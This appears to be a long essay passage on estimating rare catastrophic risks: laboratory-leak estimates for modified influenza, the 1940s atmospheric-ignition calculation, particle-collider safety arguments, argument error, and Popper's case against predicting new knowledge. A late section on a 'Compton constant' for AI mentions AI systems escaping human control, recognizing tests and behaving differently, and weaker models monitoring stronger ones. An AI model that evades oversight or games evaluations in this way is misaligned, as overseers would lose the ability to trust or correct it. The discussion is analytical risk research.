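The curve is least reliable for the most intense epidemics, which are the ones people most want to estimate. Extending it to an epidemic ten times as intense as that of 1918 gives roughly one every 2,000 years, but the data only go up to about the intensity of 1918. Other analysts use a curve with a maximum, so the worst case depends on the maximum they choose. *An extended period of elevated influenza mortality risk follows the main waves*, a study of influenza deaths, uses a curve of this kind. Both kinds of curve can fit the same small epidemics.

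### The dispute over laboratory accidents

In October 2014, the US government paused new funding for experiments expected to make influenza and two coronaviruses more harmful or more transmissible in mammals. In *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens* (2014), two supporters of the pause, the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch and the biosecurity specialist Thomas Inglesby, estimated the risk from such work on influenza. They multiplied the probability that a worker becomes infected by the probability that the infection spreads around the world.

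American laboratories handling dangerous pathogens reported four infections at biosafety level 3, the second-highest level of containment, in 2,044 laboratory-years (a laboratory-year is one laboratory working for one year). That is a rate of 0.2 percent per laboratory-year. In models of how influenza spreads, the probability that such an infection starts a pandemic is 5 to 60 percent. Multiplying the two gives an estimate of about 0.01 to 0.1 percent per laboratory-year, or one pandemic every 1,000 to 10,000 laboratory-years.

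They then estimated the deaths, assuming that a pandemic would infect 24 to 38 percent of 7 billion people and kill 1 to 60 percent of those infected. Their paper gives a range of 2 million to 1.4 billion deaths, although multiplying these figures gives about 17 million to 1.6 billion. The range is wide mainly because nobody can know what share of infected people would die from a virus that has never infected a person.

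Ron Fouchier, a virologist at the Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam, carried out some of the experiments that started the controversy. He told a symposium in December 2014 that he preferred no numbers to ridiculous ones. A month later he published his own estimate in *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets* (Fouchier 2015). He started with the same American records and lowered the probability to account for each safety measure in his laboratory, to which ten people had access. He concluded that an infection that spread to others would occur far less often than once every 33 billion years.

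For a single laboratory, the two estimates differ by a factor of about 40 million. The table breaks this down.

| Fouchier's change to the estimate | Basis | Reduces the risk by a factor of |
|---|---|---|
| Counts only infections with viruses, and counts by worker | No such infection reported in 70,000 worker-years | 14 |
| Sealed cabinets, training and working in pairs | Assumed | 10 |
| Vaccination of workers | Vaccine trials: 65 percent effective | 3 |
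| Antiviral drugs after exposure | Drug studies: 80 percent effective | 5 |
| Infected workers shed less virus | Assumed, citing studies of vaccines and drugs | 100 |
| Quarantine | Assumed from the number of contacts avoided | 100 |
| The virus spreads less well in people | Assumed from animal experiments | 2 |

Fouchier's two reductions of a hundredfold each matter most. Without them, his figure would be once every 3.3 million years. Lipsitch and Inglesby argued in *Reply to “Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets”* (2015) that drugs and vaccines would make an infected worker perhaps five to eight times less infectious, not a hundred times, and that Fouchier had no data to support the hundredfold reduction for quarantine. They also thought he had counted some protections twice, because many of the workers in the American records were already vaccinated and treated after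 exposures.

Multiplying the reductions also assumes that the safeguards fail independently, but drugs and quarantine both depend on somebody noticing the exposure. Each is credited with reducing the risk a hundredfold. If one infection in ten goes unnoticed and spreads as it would from any member of the public, the two together reduce the risk by a factor of about 10, instead of 10,000, however well they work in the other nine cases. In three accidents at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, staff took dangerous material out of containment because they wrongly believed it was safe, so the laboratories that received it had no reason to take Fouchier's precautions.

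The dispute over the first row of the table is about what infection rate to infer from a record of no infections. Fouchier treated no viral infections in n laboratory-years as a rate of less than 1/n. Lipsitch and Inglesby replied that the upper limit should be 3/n, because even at that rate there would be a 5 percent chance of seeing no infections. For 2,044 laboratory-years, this limit is 0.15 percent, not far below the 0.2 percent they had used. The limit should be higher, because many of those laboratories did not work with viruses.

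Fouchier is right that a laboratory with better safeguards should have a lower risk than average. In *Reply to "Comments on Fouchier's calculation of risk and elapsed time"* (2015), he called adjusting for safety measures "the key challenge in this debate". But his figure of 33 billion years depends on how rarely every safeguard fails at once, and nobody has observed a laboratory for long enough to support such an estimate. Undark's *The Challenges of Calculating a Lab Leak Risk* reports that SARS viruses alone escaped from laboratories at least five times in about 20 years.

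### The Gryphon assessment

The US National Institutes of Health hired Gryphon Scientific, a consulting firm, to assess the risks and benefits independently. For its report, finished in 2016, Gryphon built fault trees and ran them many times with randomly drawn inputs, as Barrett and colleagues did in their work on false alarms.

The Gryphon team found that human error dominated the risk, but they had little information about how often laboratory workers make mistakes. Two members of the team, Ritterson and Casagrande, describe in *Basic Scholarship in Biosafety Is Critically Needed To Reduce Risk* (2017) finding only one set of error rates measured in biological laboratories. They borrowed others, mainly from aerospace and nuclear power. The government had asked for the absolute risk of an accident, but Gryphon mostly gave relative risks, comparing work on modified viruses with work on natural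 ones. If an error rate is wrong for both kinds of work, the mistake largely cancels out in the comparison.

The report did contain a short passage on absolute risk, which Klotz (2015) quotes from a draft in *A Commentary and Analysis of Chapter 6 in Gryphon Scientific's Report*. Gryphon knew of no infections in about 100 laboratories over 20 years, but assumed that three had gone unreported. On that assumption, the laboratories together would cause a pandemic once every 750 to 5,000 years. Lynn Klotz, a biochemist who opposes most of this research, thought three was too low because a worker with mild influenza would probably assume they had caught it outside the laboratory.

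Gryphon assumed an infection rate close to the one Lipsitch and Inglesby took from the American records. The two estimates differ widely in the next step.

| Estimate | Infection, per laboratory-year | Chance that an infection spreads widely | Pandemic, per laboratory-year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lipsitch and Inglesby | 0.2% | 5 to 60% | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 |
| Gryphon draft, seasonal influenza | 0.15% | 0.4% | About 1 in 170,000 |
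| Fouchier | Less than 0.0001% | Less than 0.003% | Less than 1 in 33 billion |

Some of the difference between the first two rows is reasonable, because many people have some immunity to seasonal influenza and would have less to a new strain. Klotz thought Gryphon's 0.4 percent might be 50 times too low, because Gryphon required an infection to cause a local outbreak before a pandemic, a step he considered unnecessary.

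Klotz also disliked stating the risk as a number of years between pandemics. Using Gryphon's figures for a more dangerous virus in a more careful laboratory, he calculated a 1 in 5.6 million chance of a pandemic per laboratory per year. He multiplied this small probability by the 90 million people he thought such a pandemic might kill and got an expected 16 deaths per laboratory per year. He doubted that any ethics board would approve an experiment with that expected death toll.

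Readers have drawn different estimates from the report. According to Undark, the final version estimated that an infection would occur every 3 to 8.5 years in the United States, with a 1 in 250 chance of leading to a pandemic. Together, these figures imply one pandemic every 750 to 2,100 years. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* used the same report but gave a yearly pandemic probability of 0.002 to 0.1 percent, or one every 1,000 to 50,000 years. Rocco Casagrande, who led the assessment, told Undark that readers could find a passage in the report to support any argument, as they could with the Bible.

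### When somebody intends the harm

Accident records from one laboratory are useful for estimating the risk in another because, as Gryphon's analysts reasoned, workers make mistakes such as overfilling a tube equally often whatever they are handling. Past attacks are a poor guide to the next one because there are very few of them, and because an attacker chooses a pathogen and a target and can change plans when defences improve. *Gain-of-Function Research*, an ethical analysis, describes the risk of deliberate misuse as especially difficult, and perhaps impossible, to estimate with confidence.

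Gryphon calculated how often an attack would have to happen to be as dangerous as accidents, which avoided the need to put a probability on intent. *Risk and Benefit Analysis (RBA) of Gain of Function Research* (Casagrande, 2016) gave this frequency as once every 50 to 200 years for an incident in which someone steals infectious material and secretly infects a member of the public. Such incidents can be much rarer than accidents and still matter as much, because laboratories monitor and isolate exposed workers, while nobody would be monitoring the victim of a secret attack. Casagrande argued from past incidents that security deserved as much attention as accidents.

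This is a break-even point, not a forecast. It lets readers judge whether attacks are rarer than once in 200 years, which is easier than estimating how likely they are. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* nevertheless doubled Gryphon's accident figure to include deliberate misuse. It then multiplied by four, assuming that a quarter of such research takes place in the United States, to get a worldwide figure of 0.016 to 0.8 percent a year. The doubling is justified only if attacks happen at about the break-even rate, which is a guess.

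### New organisms and new helpers

A modified pathogen is partly a known hazard and partly an undiscovered one. We can estimate its accident rate from older work, but not how easily it would spread among people or how many it would kill. Animal experiments help only a little. When six ferrets caught one of Fouchier's modified viruses through the air, none died. Lipsitch and Inglesby pointed out that this result is compatible with any probability of death up to 46 percent in ferrets, and that people may react differently.

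Experts give much higher probabilities of catastrophe for engineered pathogens than for natural ones. *Four New Horsemen of an Apocalypse?*, a review of several kinds of catastrophe, reports a survey taken at a conference in Oxford in 2008. The median participant gave a natural pandemic a 5 percent chance of killing more than a billion people before 2100 and a 0.05 percent chance of causing human extinction. For an engineered pandemic the figures were 10 percent and 2 percent, which are 2 and 40 times as high. The philosopher Toby Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe from an engineered pandemic at 3 percent over a century, 300 times his figure for a natural one. The 40-fold and 300-fold ratios could not have come from records of past outbreaks.

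AI makes the risk harder to estimate because it might help people who lack the skills to cause an epidemic. The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed specialists and superforecasters for *Forecasting LLM-enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (2025). The median specialist gave a 0.3 percent yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic killing more than 100,000 people. The median rose to 1.5 percent if AI could match a team of expert virologists on a troubleshooting test. It fell to 0.4 percent with safeguards also in place on AI models and on the sale of synthetic DNA.

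Hong and colleagues tested one part of this chain in a randomized trial published in February 2026. They gave 153 novices a series of laboratory tasks and let about half of them use AI models as well as the internet. Four people in the AI group (5.2 percent) completed the main tasks, compared with five (6.6 percent) in the internet-only group. With so few successes, the true effect of AI could lie anywhere between cutting the success rate to about a fifth and nearly tripling it.

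The trial does not refute the forecast, because it used models from mid-2025 and AI has improved a great deal since then. It also measured whether novices could do the laboratory work, while the specialists were estimating the chance of an epidemic, which requires someone who wants to cause one as well. A better trial could narrow the range for laboratory skill but leave the probability of an attack almost as uncertain.

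### How many small events would be enough

More records would improve some of these estimates. Ritterson and Casagrande wrote that the United States had no complete system for tracking laboratory accidents and near misses, and no count of the high-containment laboratories in operation. They wanted a tracking system modelled on the one in aviation. In 1974 an airliner crashed near Washington, killing 92 people. A few weeks earlier, another airline's crew had narrowly escaped an accident with the same cause, but that airline had warned only its own pilots. The government then set up a system for reporting mistakes without blame. The accident rate has since fallen to about a third of its earlier level, though other improvements may have contributed. *High Risk Research* (2026), a report by the US Congress's auditors, the GAO, still found that the health department should publish more about how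 it assesses the risk of modifying dangerous pathogens.

A register of accidents could soon give a good estimate of how often workers become infected, but it would take far longer to show how often an infection becomes a pandemic. Analysts using the record alone would need about 750 infections without a pandemic to be 95 percent confident that the chance is no higher than Gryphon's 1 in 250. At one infection every 3 to 8.5 years, that would take 2,000 to 6,500 years. So this part of the estimate has to come from models of how diseases spread, and Lipsitch and Inglesby, Gryphon and Fouchier disagree most about it.

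## Argument error: igniting the atmosphere and particle colliders

The physicists who built the first atomic bomb had no accident records to consult, but they understood most of the science behind the bomb, so they could calculate whether it would do something far worse than they intended. Anyone who relies on such a calculation has to allow for *argument error*, the possibility that the theory, model or calculation behind an estimate is flawed.

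### Could a bomb ignite the air?

Edward Teller raised the fear that a fission bomb might ignite the atmosphere at a meeting of physicists in Berkeley in 1942, as Wiescher and Langanke (2024) recount in *Manhattan Project Astrophysics*. A fission bomb gets its energy by splitting heavy nuclei, but light nuclei can also release energy by fusing if they are hot enough to collide despite the electric repulsion between them. Air is mostly nitrogen. If the bomb made some nitrogen nuclei fuse, and this released enough energy to make their neighbours fuse, the reaction might spread through the whole atmosphere.

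Robert Oppenheimer, soon to be director of the Los Alamos laboratory, took the possibility of igniting the atmosphere seriously enough to travel to Michigan and tell Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders. According to Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World*, the physicist Hans Bethe found unjustified assumptions in Edward Teller's calculations and later said, "I didn't believe it from the first minute."

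Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller set out the calculation in a report dated August 1946, a year after the first test. References survive to an unpublished version from 1943, so we can't be sure how closely the later report follows the wartime reasoning. Its method is to compare how fast fusion would heat a region of air with how fast the region would lose that heat:

1. For the gain, they assumed that two nitrogen nuclei fused whenever they came into contact, and that each fusion released as much energy as the most energetic reaction they thought at all common, which produces magnesium and helium.
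2. For the loss, they considered electrons. Hot nuclei pass energy to the electrons around them, and the electrons give off radiation as they swerve past nuclei. Air is so transparent to this radiation that most of it escapes.
3. They divided the loss by the gain and called the result the safety factor. At lower temperatures it is in the thousands. It shrinks as the air gets hotter, and reaches a minimum of about 1.6 at roughly 100 billion degrees.
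4. They then asked how much air a bomb would have to heat. In a small region, the fast helium nuclei fly out before they can heat anything. These nuclei travel about 57 metres in air, so the hot region would need at least that radius.

The safety factor is as low as 1.6 only at a temperature that no bomb could produce over such a large region. *Nuclear physics of Alex Zhao's comment*, a 2026 essay that works through the report, finds that the first test bomb supplied roughly a hundred-millionth of the energy needed. The physicists also overstated the gain on purpose, and later measurements suggest that nitrogen nuclei fuse at most half as readily as they assumed.

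Konopinski, Marvin and Teller did not claim to have ruled out every way the atmosphere could ignite. They wrote that some "less simple mode of burning" might sustain itself, and that even a reaction that stopped after a few hundred metres might contaminate the whole world. They thought further work "highly desirable" because the argument was complex and had little experimental support.

Other physicists reached the same conclusion by different routes. The worry about ocean water was its hydrogen. Bethe explained in an article on the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* website that even at 20 million degrees, ordinary hydrogen would take billions of years to burn, too slow for an explosion by a factor of at least 10¹⁷. In 1979 Thomas Weaver and Lowell Wood, at the Livermore weapons laboratory, calculated what it would take to make the oceans explode. The water would need about twenty times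 as much deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, as it contains, and a bomb of 20 million megatons would have to set it off.

### Compton's three in a million

The 1946 report contains a safety factor but no probability. The best-known probability of igniting the atmosphere comes from an interview that Compton gave to the novelist Pearl Buck in 1959, and writers have repeated it in at least three forms. The physicist H. C. Dudley, whose 1975 article is discussed in Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*, took the figure from Buck as three in a million. Horgan, in *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, gives it as slightly less than one in three million. A recent paper on AI gives it as less than three in 100,000. The highest of these figures is 90 times the lowest.

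It is also unclear what the figure of three in a million measured. *Nuclear physics of Alex Zhao's comment* treats it as the greatest risk that Compton was willing to accept, and doubts his account in any case. If so, the figure measured Compton's caution rather than the chance of igniting the atmosphere. No known calculation derives that probability from the physics, and it is hard to see how one could. To get a probability from a safety factor of 1.6, the physicists would have needed to know how likely they were to have made a mistake large enough to eliminate that margin.

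The physicists gave conflicting accounts of how sure they had been. Bethe told Horgan that he had been completely certain, but shortly after the war he told a Senate committee only that ignition seemed "extremely unlikely", as Time reported. Teller later said that Konopinski had "proved" a reaction could not spread under any circumstances, according to Time's *The Work of Many Men*, a stronger claim than the two had made in their report. But in October 1945 Teller wrote to Enrico Fermi that the risk had been greater at the first test than it would be with a hydrogen bomb, because in July the physicists had been extrapolating further from known facts. When the flash at that test lasted longer than James Conant, a senior administrator of the project, expected, his first thought was that the atmosphere had caught fire.

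In March 1946, before an underwater test, the physicist Percy Bridgman admitted that he knew little nuclear physics, but he thought that even the best human intellect lacked the imagination to foresee what might happen so far beyond past experience. He objected to relying on the calculation at all, so rechecking it would not address his concern.

### Castle Bravo

Eight years later, some of the same laboratory's physicists seriously underestimated the yield of a hydrogen bomb. The United States tested the bomb, code-named Castle Bravo, in the Marshall Islands on 1 March 1954. They had predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons, but the actual yield was 15. Fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the fishermen died.

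*Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) uses the test as an example of a model failing even though the theory behind it was sound. The bomb's fuel contained two kinds of lithium, and the designers' model left out the reactions of one, lithium-7, which turned out to supply most of the energy. The designers were expert physicists who knew the experiment was dangerous and had every reason to get the yield right.

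Castle Bravo's actual yield was about two to four times the prediction. An error of that size in the ignition calculation would have exceeded the safety factor of 1.6. But the case against ignition was strong because it also relied on the energy needed to heat a sphere of air 57 metres in radius to 100 billion degrees, and the same error would have made almost no difference there. That energy is more than 10,000 megatons, about a thousand times Castle Bravo's yield of 15 megatons.

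### The probability that the argument is wrong

Ord and colleagues wanted a general way to allow for such mistakes. Suppose a safety report puts the probability of a catastrophe at one in a billion. They point out that this is the probability of the catastrophe *if the report's argument is sound*. Write X for the catastrophe and A for the argument being sound. Either the argument is sound or it isn't, so the probability of X is the sum of two parts:

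P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

The report supplies only P(X | A). Ord and colleagues suppose that the argument looks very solid and has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed. They also suppose that catastrophe is unlikely even if it is flawed, and give that a probability of one in a thousand as well. Then:

P(X) = 0.000000001 × 0.999 + 0.001 × 0.001 ≈ 0.000001

The result is just over one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure. Almost all of it comes from the second part, so finding out whether the argument is sound could change the result far more than making the report's calculation more precise.

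"Probing the Improbable" divides the ways an argument can fail into three. The theory may be inadequate, as when Lord Kelvin calculated from the Earth's heat that it was 20 to 40 million years old, before anyone knew that radioactivity was warming it. The model may leave something out, as the yield prediction for the Castle Bravo nuclear test did. Or the calculation may contain a mistake, as when NASA lost its Mars Climate Orbiter in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units and another expected metric ones.

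An argument is sound if its theory is adequate (T), its model is adequate (M) and its calculation is correct (C). The probability of this is P(T) × P(M | T) × P(C), assuming that calculation errors are independent of the choice of theory and model. If each of these three probabilities is 99 percent, the argument has about a 97 percent chance of being sound.

Retraction rates and calculation errors give a rough guide to how often published arguments fail. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 and 10 of every 1,000 papers if all of them received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Hospital staff make dosing errors in roughly 1 to 2 percent of cases, even though a wrong dose can kill. From this, Ord and colleagues think a one in a thousand chance of a mistake per simple calculation is reasonable. Most of the retracted papers were in medicine, and a physics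 argument that many hostile readers have checked should be more reliable than an average paper, but many flawed papers are never retracted.

### Colliders and lucky survivors

Ord and colleagues used particle accelerators as a current example. The Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), near New York, and the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), near Geneva, smash particles together at very high energies. Critics feared three disasters. A collision might tip empty space into a lower energy state, which would spread at the speed of light and destroy everything it reached. It might produce a clump of *strange matter*, a hypothetical substance that could convert ordinary nuclei into more of itself. Or it might create a black hole that swallowed the Earth.

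Physicists had a good general argument that colliders were safe. Cosmic rays, fast particles from space, have been striking the Earth, the Moon and the stars for billions of years, many at much higher energies than any accelerator can reach. If such collisions were dangerous, they should have destroyed these bodies long ago.

This reply is incomplete, because a cosmic ray hits stationary matter and whatever it produces flies off at great speed. Two accelerator beams meeting head-on could produce something slow enough to stay and do harm. So a 1999 study, on which RHIC's safety case partly relied, considered cosmic rays that collide with each other in open space. Any strange matter they made would slow down in the galaxy's magnetic fields, end up inside new stars and make them explode. By comparing the explosions this would cause with the number astronomers observe, the study put the risk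 at less than 2 in a billion per year of operation.

Ord and colleagues counted about 30 steps in that argument. If each had a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3 percent. The chance that the argument is flawed and disaster occurs would then exceed the study's own figure, unless the chance of disaster given a flaw was below about 1 in 1.5 million.

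After RHIC had run for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom published a paper pointing out a flaw in the cosmic ray argument. Nobody can observe that their own planet has been destroyed, so the Earth's survival is weaker evidence of safety than it looks. Suppose there are two possible universes, one in which planets nearly always survive and one in which 90 percent have been destroyed by now. A planet picked at random is ten times as likely to have survived in the first universe. But the people asking the question are on a surviving planet in both, so finding the Earth intact does not by itself favour either. This *observer selection effect* does not undermine all of the evidence. Astronomers on Earth would live to see the explosion if strange matter destroyed a distant star, though nobody could observe the arrival of a lower energy state of empty space.

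Tegmark and Bostrom got around the problem by considering when the Earth formed. If something kept destroying planets, most of the survivors at any time would be young, and observers, who take billions of years to evolve, would mostly live on planets that formed early in the universe's history. Since the Earth formed fairly late, they put the risk from accelerators at less than one in a trillion per year.

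Ord and colleagues present this as proof that an important safety argument can contain a flaw that experts miss for years. The corrected limit was far lower than the earlier one, so the flaw had not concealed a danger.

In 2008, Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano gave a three-layer argument that black holes made at the LHC would not endanger the Earth. First, several theories imply that such tiny black holes would evaporate at once. Second, if they did not evaporate, they would probably keep an electric charge, in which case the Earth would already have trapped similar ones made by cosmic rays, and it has survived. Third, if they were both stable and neutral, they would either need longer to consume the Earth than the planet has left or have already destroyed dense old stars that astronomers can still see. Disaster would require all three layers to fail. Ord and colleagues praised this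 design because each layer covers some of the cases in which the previous one is wrong.

They nevertheless argued that it was not enough. If the Earth's destruction means at least 6.5 billion deaths and society accepts at most 1,000 expected deaths from an experiment, then P(X | not A) × P(not A) must be below about 1.5 in 10 million. Even if only 1 argument in 10,000 of this quality were flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15 percent. They thought it too bold to assume this without an argument. But the corrected RHIC estimate is one reason to think that a flawed safety argument can easily have a true conclusion, and a physicist who thinks flawed safety arguments usually do could reasonably put that chance below 0.15 percent.

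The LHC has run for years without a catastrophe. This is only limited reassurance for anyone who accepts Tegmark and Bostrom's point, because if a catastrophe had killed everyone, nobody would be left to observe it.

### Objections to counting errors

Ord and colleagues accept the objection that, in general, a mistake might just as well make an estimate too high as too low. But when an argument puts a risk at one in a billion, the true risk could be much higher and only very slightly lower, so allowing for error raises the estimate. If an argument put the risk at 99.9999 percent, allowing for error would lower it.

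A more serious difficulty is that P(X | not A) is a guess. It is the probability of the disaster if our best reasoning about it is wrong, and in that case we have little else to base an estimate on. If we change the guess in the first example from one in a thousand to one in a million, the final probability falls from about one in a million to about two in a billion, close to the original report. Ord and colleagues concede that nobody has much idea what value to use, so for the LHC they worked backwards from an acceptable risk to the value it would require, which shows what people have to believe to accept the experiment but not whether they should believe it.

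Ord and colleagues argue that a safety case can be good enough even if every argument might be flawed, because a second, independent argument reduces the chance that both are wrong. If two independent arguments each have a one in a thousand chance of being wrong, the chance that both are wrong is one in a million. But safety arguments often share a theory or an assumption, so they are not truly independent. Similarly, drugs and quarantine in a laboratory both depend on somebody noticing the exposure.

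Taken to its limit, this reasoning might imply that nobody should drop a pencil, since nobody can prove that a falling pencil won't end the world. Ord and colleagues reply that there is no plausible way for it to do so, and that the world seems just as likely to end because someone did *not* drop the pencil, so the two tiny risks cancel out. This reply depends heavily on what counts as plausible. Teller's nitrogen reaction was a definite mechanism and so deserved a calculation, but the reply gives no clear rule for a worry like Bridgman's, which was about what might happen in new territory and involved no specific mechanism.

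Ord and colleagues also apply this reasoning to their own argument. If there is a 90 percent chance that they are wrong and that people should take safety reports at face value, the estimate in their example becomes 0.9 × one in a billion plus 0.1 × one in a million. The result is about one in 10 million, which is still about 100 times the figure in the report.

### What happens to a 10 percent estimate

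The formula gives a weighted average, so P(X) always lies between the probability of X if the argument is sound and the probability if it is not. When an argument puts a risk at one in a billion, allowing for the chance that the argument is flawed can barely lower the estimate, but it can raise it a lot. An estimate of 10 percent, like the invented figure for AI catastrophe at the start, is far enough from zero that the same adjustment can noticeably raise or lower it.

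| Estimate if the argument is sound | Chance that the argument is flawed | Probability if it is flawed | Combined probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in a billion | 0.1% | 0.1% | About 1 in a million |
| 10% | 0.1% | 1% | 9.99% |
| 10% | 0.1% | 40% | 10.03% |
| 10% | 50% | 1% | 5.5% |
| 10% | 50% | 40% | 25% |

If the argument behind a 10 percent estimate is as reliable as a good physics paper, the possibility that it is wrong hardly changes the estimate. Ord and colleagues make this point with the example of a change from 10 to 10.001 percent. But an argument about a technology that nobody has built may well be as likely to be wrong as right. The possibility of error then matters a great deal, and whether it raises or lowers the estimate depends on what someone would believe about AI without the argument. A person who thinks new technologies are normally safe will lower the estimate, and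 one who thinks more capable agents normally displace less capable ones will raise it.

The lesson of the colliders applies to anyone who claims that the risk from AI is one in a billion. They would need to be almost certain that their argument is sound, and almost certain that AI would be safe even if the argument failed. The lesson is not a reason to raise every estimate of the risk from AI.

### A Compton constant for AI

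In 2025 Tegmark and colleagues proposed that AI developers make a calculation like the one they attribute to Compton. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* they define the *Compton constant* as the probability that a very powerful AI will escape human control. They call the story about Compton apocryphal and acknowledge that their tests of human oversight of AI are simplified. Tegmark told reporters that companies must calculate the Compton constant because saying "we feel good about it" was not enough. PC Gamer's *AI experts are calling for safety calculations akin to Compton's A-bomb tests* gives his own estimate as 90 percent.

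The probability of losing control in a single attempt is not enough to measure the risk if people use the same method of control repeatedly. If attempts are independent and the probability of losing control is p in each, the chance of still being in control after n attempts is (1 − p)ⁿ. For p = 1 percent, this falls to about one half after 69 attempts. The physicists who studied atmospheric ignition needed no such adjustment, because their argument covered every bomb up to a size that nobody was going to build.

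Comparisons with the 1945 atomic bomb test are common and often inaccurate. In a comment on a 2026 petition to slow AI development, the OpenAI researcher Alex Zhao wrote that Manhattan Project scientists had feared they might ignite the atmosphere and had run the test anyway. *Nuclear physics of Alex Zhao's comment* objects that the physicists had investigated this possibility and rejected it by the time of the test. They had a specific mechanism to examine, and knew enough about energy and radiation to compare the processes that would sustain ignition with those that would stop it.

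An AI developer has no such pair of quantities. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) notes that discussions of a sudden loss of control tend to pay less attention to concrete scenarios and risk models. Even for a concrete scenario, no tested theory predicts from an AI system's design whether it will try to escape control, or how capable it would have to be to succeed.

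The physicists could also allow for their ignorance by choosing cautious assumptions. They did not know how readily nitrogen fused, so they assumed that it fused at every contact, knowing that this exaggerated the danger. With AI it is often unclear which assumption is the cautious one. Nitrogen reacts in the same way whether or not anyone is measuring it, but an AI system that behaves well in a test may be safe or may have recognized the test.

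Developers could still measure how often a weaker AI system catches a stronger one misbehaving, and the results would help compare methods of control. But calculating a Compton constant from them requires assuming that systems far more capable than any tested will follow the same pattern. The probability that this assumption is wrong is P(not A) in Ord and colleagues' formula, and for AI it could easily be the largest number in the formula.

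## Can undiscovered knowledge be predicted?

Someone estimating the danger from an uninvented technology does not know how it will work, whereas the physicists who checked whether an atomic bomb could ignite the air knew which reaction they were worried about. The philosopher Karl Popper and several later writers argued that this lack of knowledge makes rational prediction impossible. If they are right, a percentage for the arrival of AGI reflects only the forecaster's state of mind.

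### Popper's argument

Popper was attacking *historicism*, the belief that history follows laws from which we can work out its next stages. Marxism was his main example. *Can we predict the future course of history?* notes that Popper thought his criticisms from the 1930s had shown only that historicism was a poor method. In a 1957 preface to his book *The Poverty of Historicism*, he claimed to have refuted it on purely logical grounds:

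1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
2. Nobody can predict the future growth of scientific knowledge by rational or scientific methods.
3. Therefore, nobody can predict the future course of history.

Few people would deny the first premise, but the influence of knowledge is a matter of degree. *Historical Laws*, a 1959 review by the philosopher Herbert Marcuse, quotes Popper as saying that knowledge has "strongly influenced" history. New knowledge will change the world of 2126 far more than the world of next week, so the argument is much stronger for distant dates.

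Popper defended the second premise by arguing that anyone who could work out today exactly what scientists will discover tomorrow would have made the discovery today. He applied this argument to any predictor, including a calculating machine or a whole society of scientists. A machine could calculate its own future results only by producing them, and by then it would be too late to predict them.

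Popper did not reject all social prediction. In his view, an economist could still predict that a certain policy will cause a shortage under certain conditions. He ruled out predictions only to the extent that new knowledge could affect the predicted events, and he was writing about predictions of what will happen, not about probabilities.

### Describing the wheel

In 1981 the moral philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre retold an illustration of Popper's. Two people in the Old Stone Age are discussing the future, and one predicts that somebody will invent the wheel within ten years. The other asks what a wheel is. The first describes a rim, spokes and a hub, and then realizes that he has just invented the wheel by describing it, so nobody else will.

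MacIntyre limited the argument to *radically* new concepts. Jules Verne wrote about flying machines before anyone had built an aeroplane, but a person who knows about birds and machines can combine the two ideas. By this test, AGI is more like the flying machine than the wheel, because novelists combined the ideas of a machine and a human mind before anyone had built an electronic computer. Building AGI may still require a radically new concept, but we cannot determine whether it does from MacIntyre's argument.

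MacIntyre also argued from mathematical logic that the future of mathematics is unpredictable, but his conclusion does not follow. He considered a program that predicts which unproved statements in a branch of mathematics will be proved within ten years. He thought it would need a mechanical test for telling provable statements from unprovable ones, and in 1936 Alonzo Church proved that no such test exists for any system rich enough to express arithmetic. Church ruled out a test that is right about every statement, but MacIntyre's program has to identify only some of the statements that will be proved. A program could do that, with some mistakes, by choosing problems similar to those mathematicians have recently solved.

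### Prediction and prophecy

The physicist David Deutsch extended Popper's argument to probabilities. Zender's *The Unknowable Future* quotes his rule that no good explanation can predict an outcome, "or the probability of an outcome", when new knowledge will significantly affect it. Deutsch uses *prediction* for conclusions about the future that follow from good explanations, and *prophecy* for claims to know what nobody can know yet.

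In *Against Bayesianism*, the podcaster Joe Walker asked Deutsch why the future of civilization is unpredictable in principle. Deutsch gave the example of someone forecasting energy production in 1900. Physicists had only just discovered radioactivity and did not know that it could be a source of power, so the forecaster would have left out nuclear energy. Even knowing that nuclear power was coming might not have helped. The forecaster might have concluded that people would burn much less fossil fuel and that carbon dioxide would not build up in the air, without foreseeing that an environmental movement would turn many people against nuclear power.

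Deutsch accepts a probability if it comes from a good explanation of a physical process. For example, astronomers can calculate the chance that a rock from the asteroid belt will hit the Earth in the next thousand years. But he rejects Toby Ord's estimate that there is a one in six chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years.

The asteroid example fits his rule less well than it seems to. Deutsch also wants people to develop ways of deflecting asteroids, and over a thousand years they may well succeed. The astronomers' figure is therefore the chance of an impact if nobody intervenes. To estimate the actual chance of an impact, someone has to judge how likely people are to learn to deflect the asteroid. Deutsch makes a similar judgement about Mars. He agrees that people could one day move the planet, but he trusts predictions of its orbit because moving it would take extreme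 changes in the human condition.

### Wiles on the morning of his proof

*Refuting longtermism with Fermat's Last Theorem*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, applies Deutsch's view to AGI. Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is a whole number greater than 2. The mathematician Andrew Wiles announced a proof in 1993, but it contained a gap. On the morning of 19 September 1994, he was close to giving up, although nobody was better placed to judge how close he was to a solution. He took a last look at his method to understand why it could not work, and suddenly saw how to repair the proof. The essayist thinks AI researchers are in the same position, because nobody can tell how large a gap in knowledge is until somebody has closed it.

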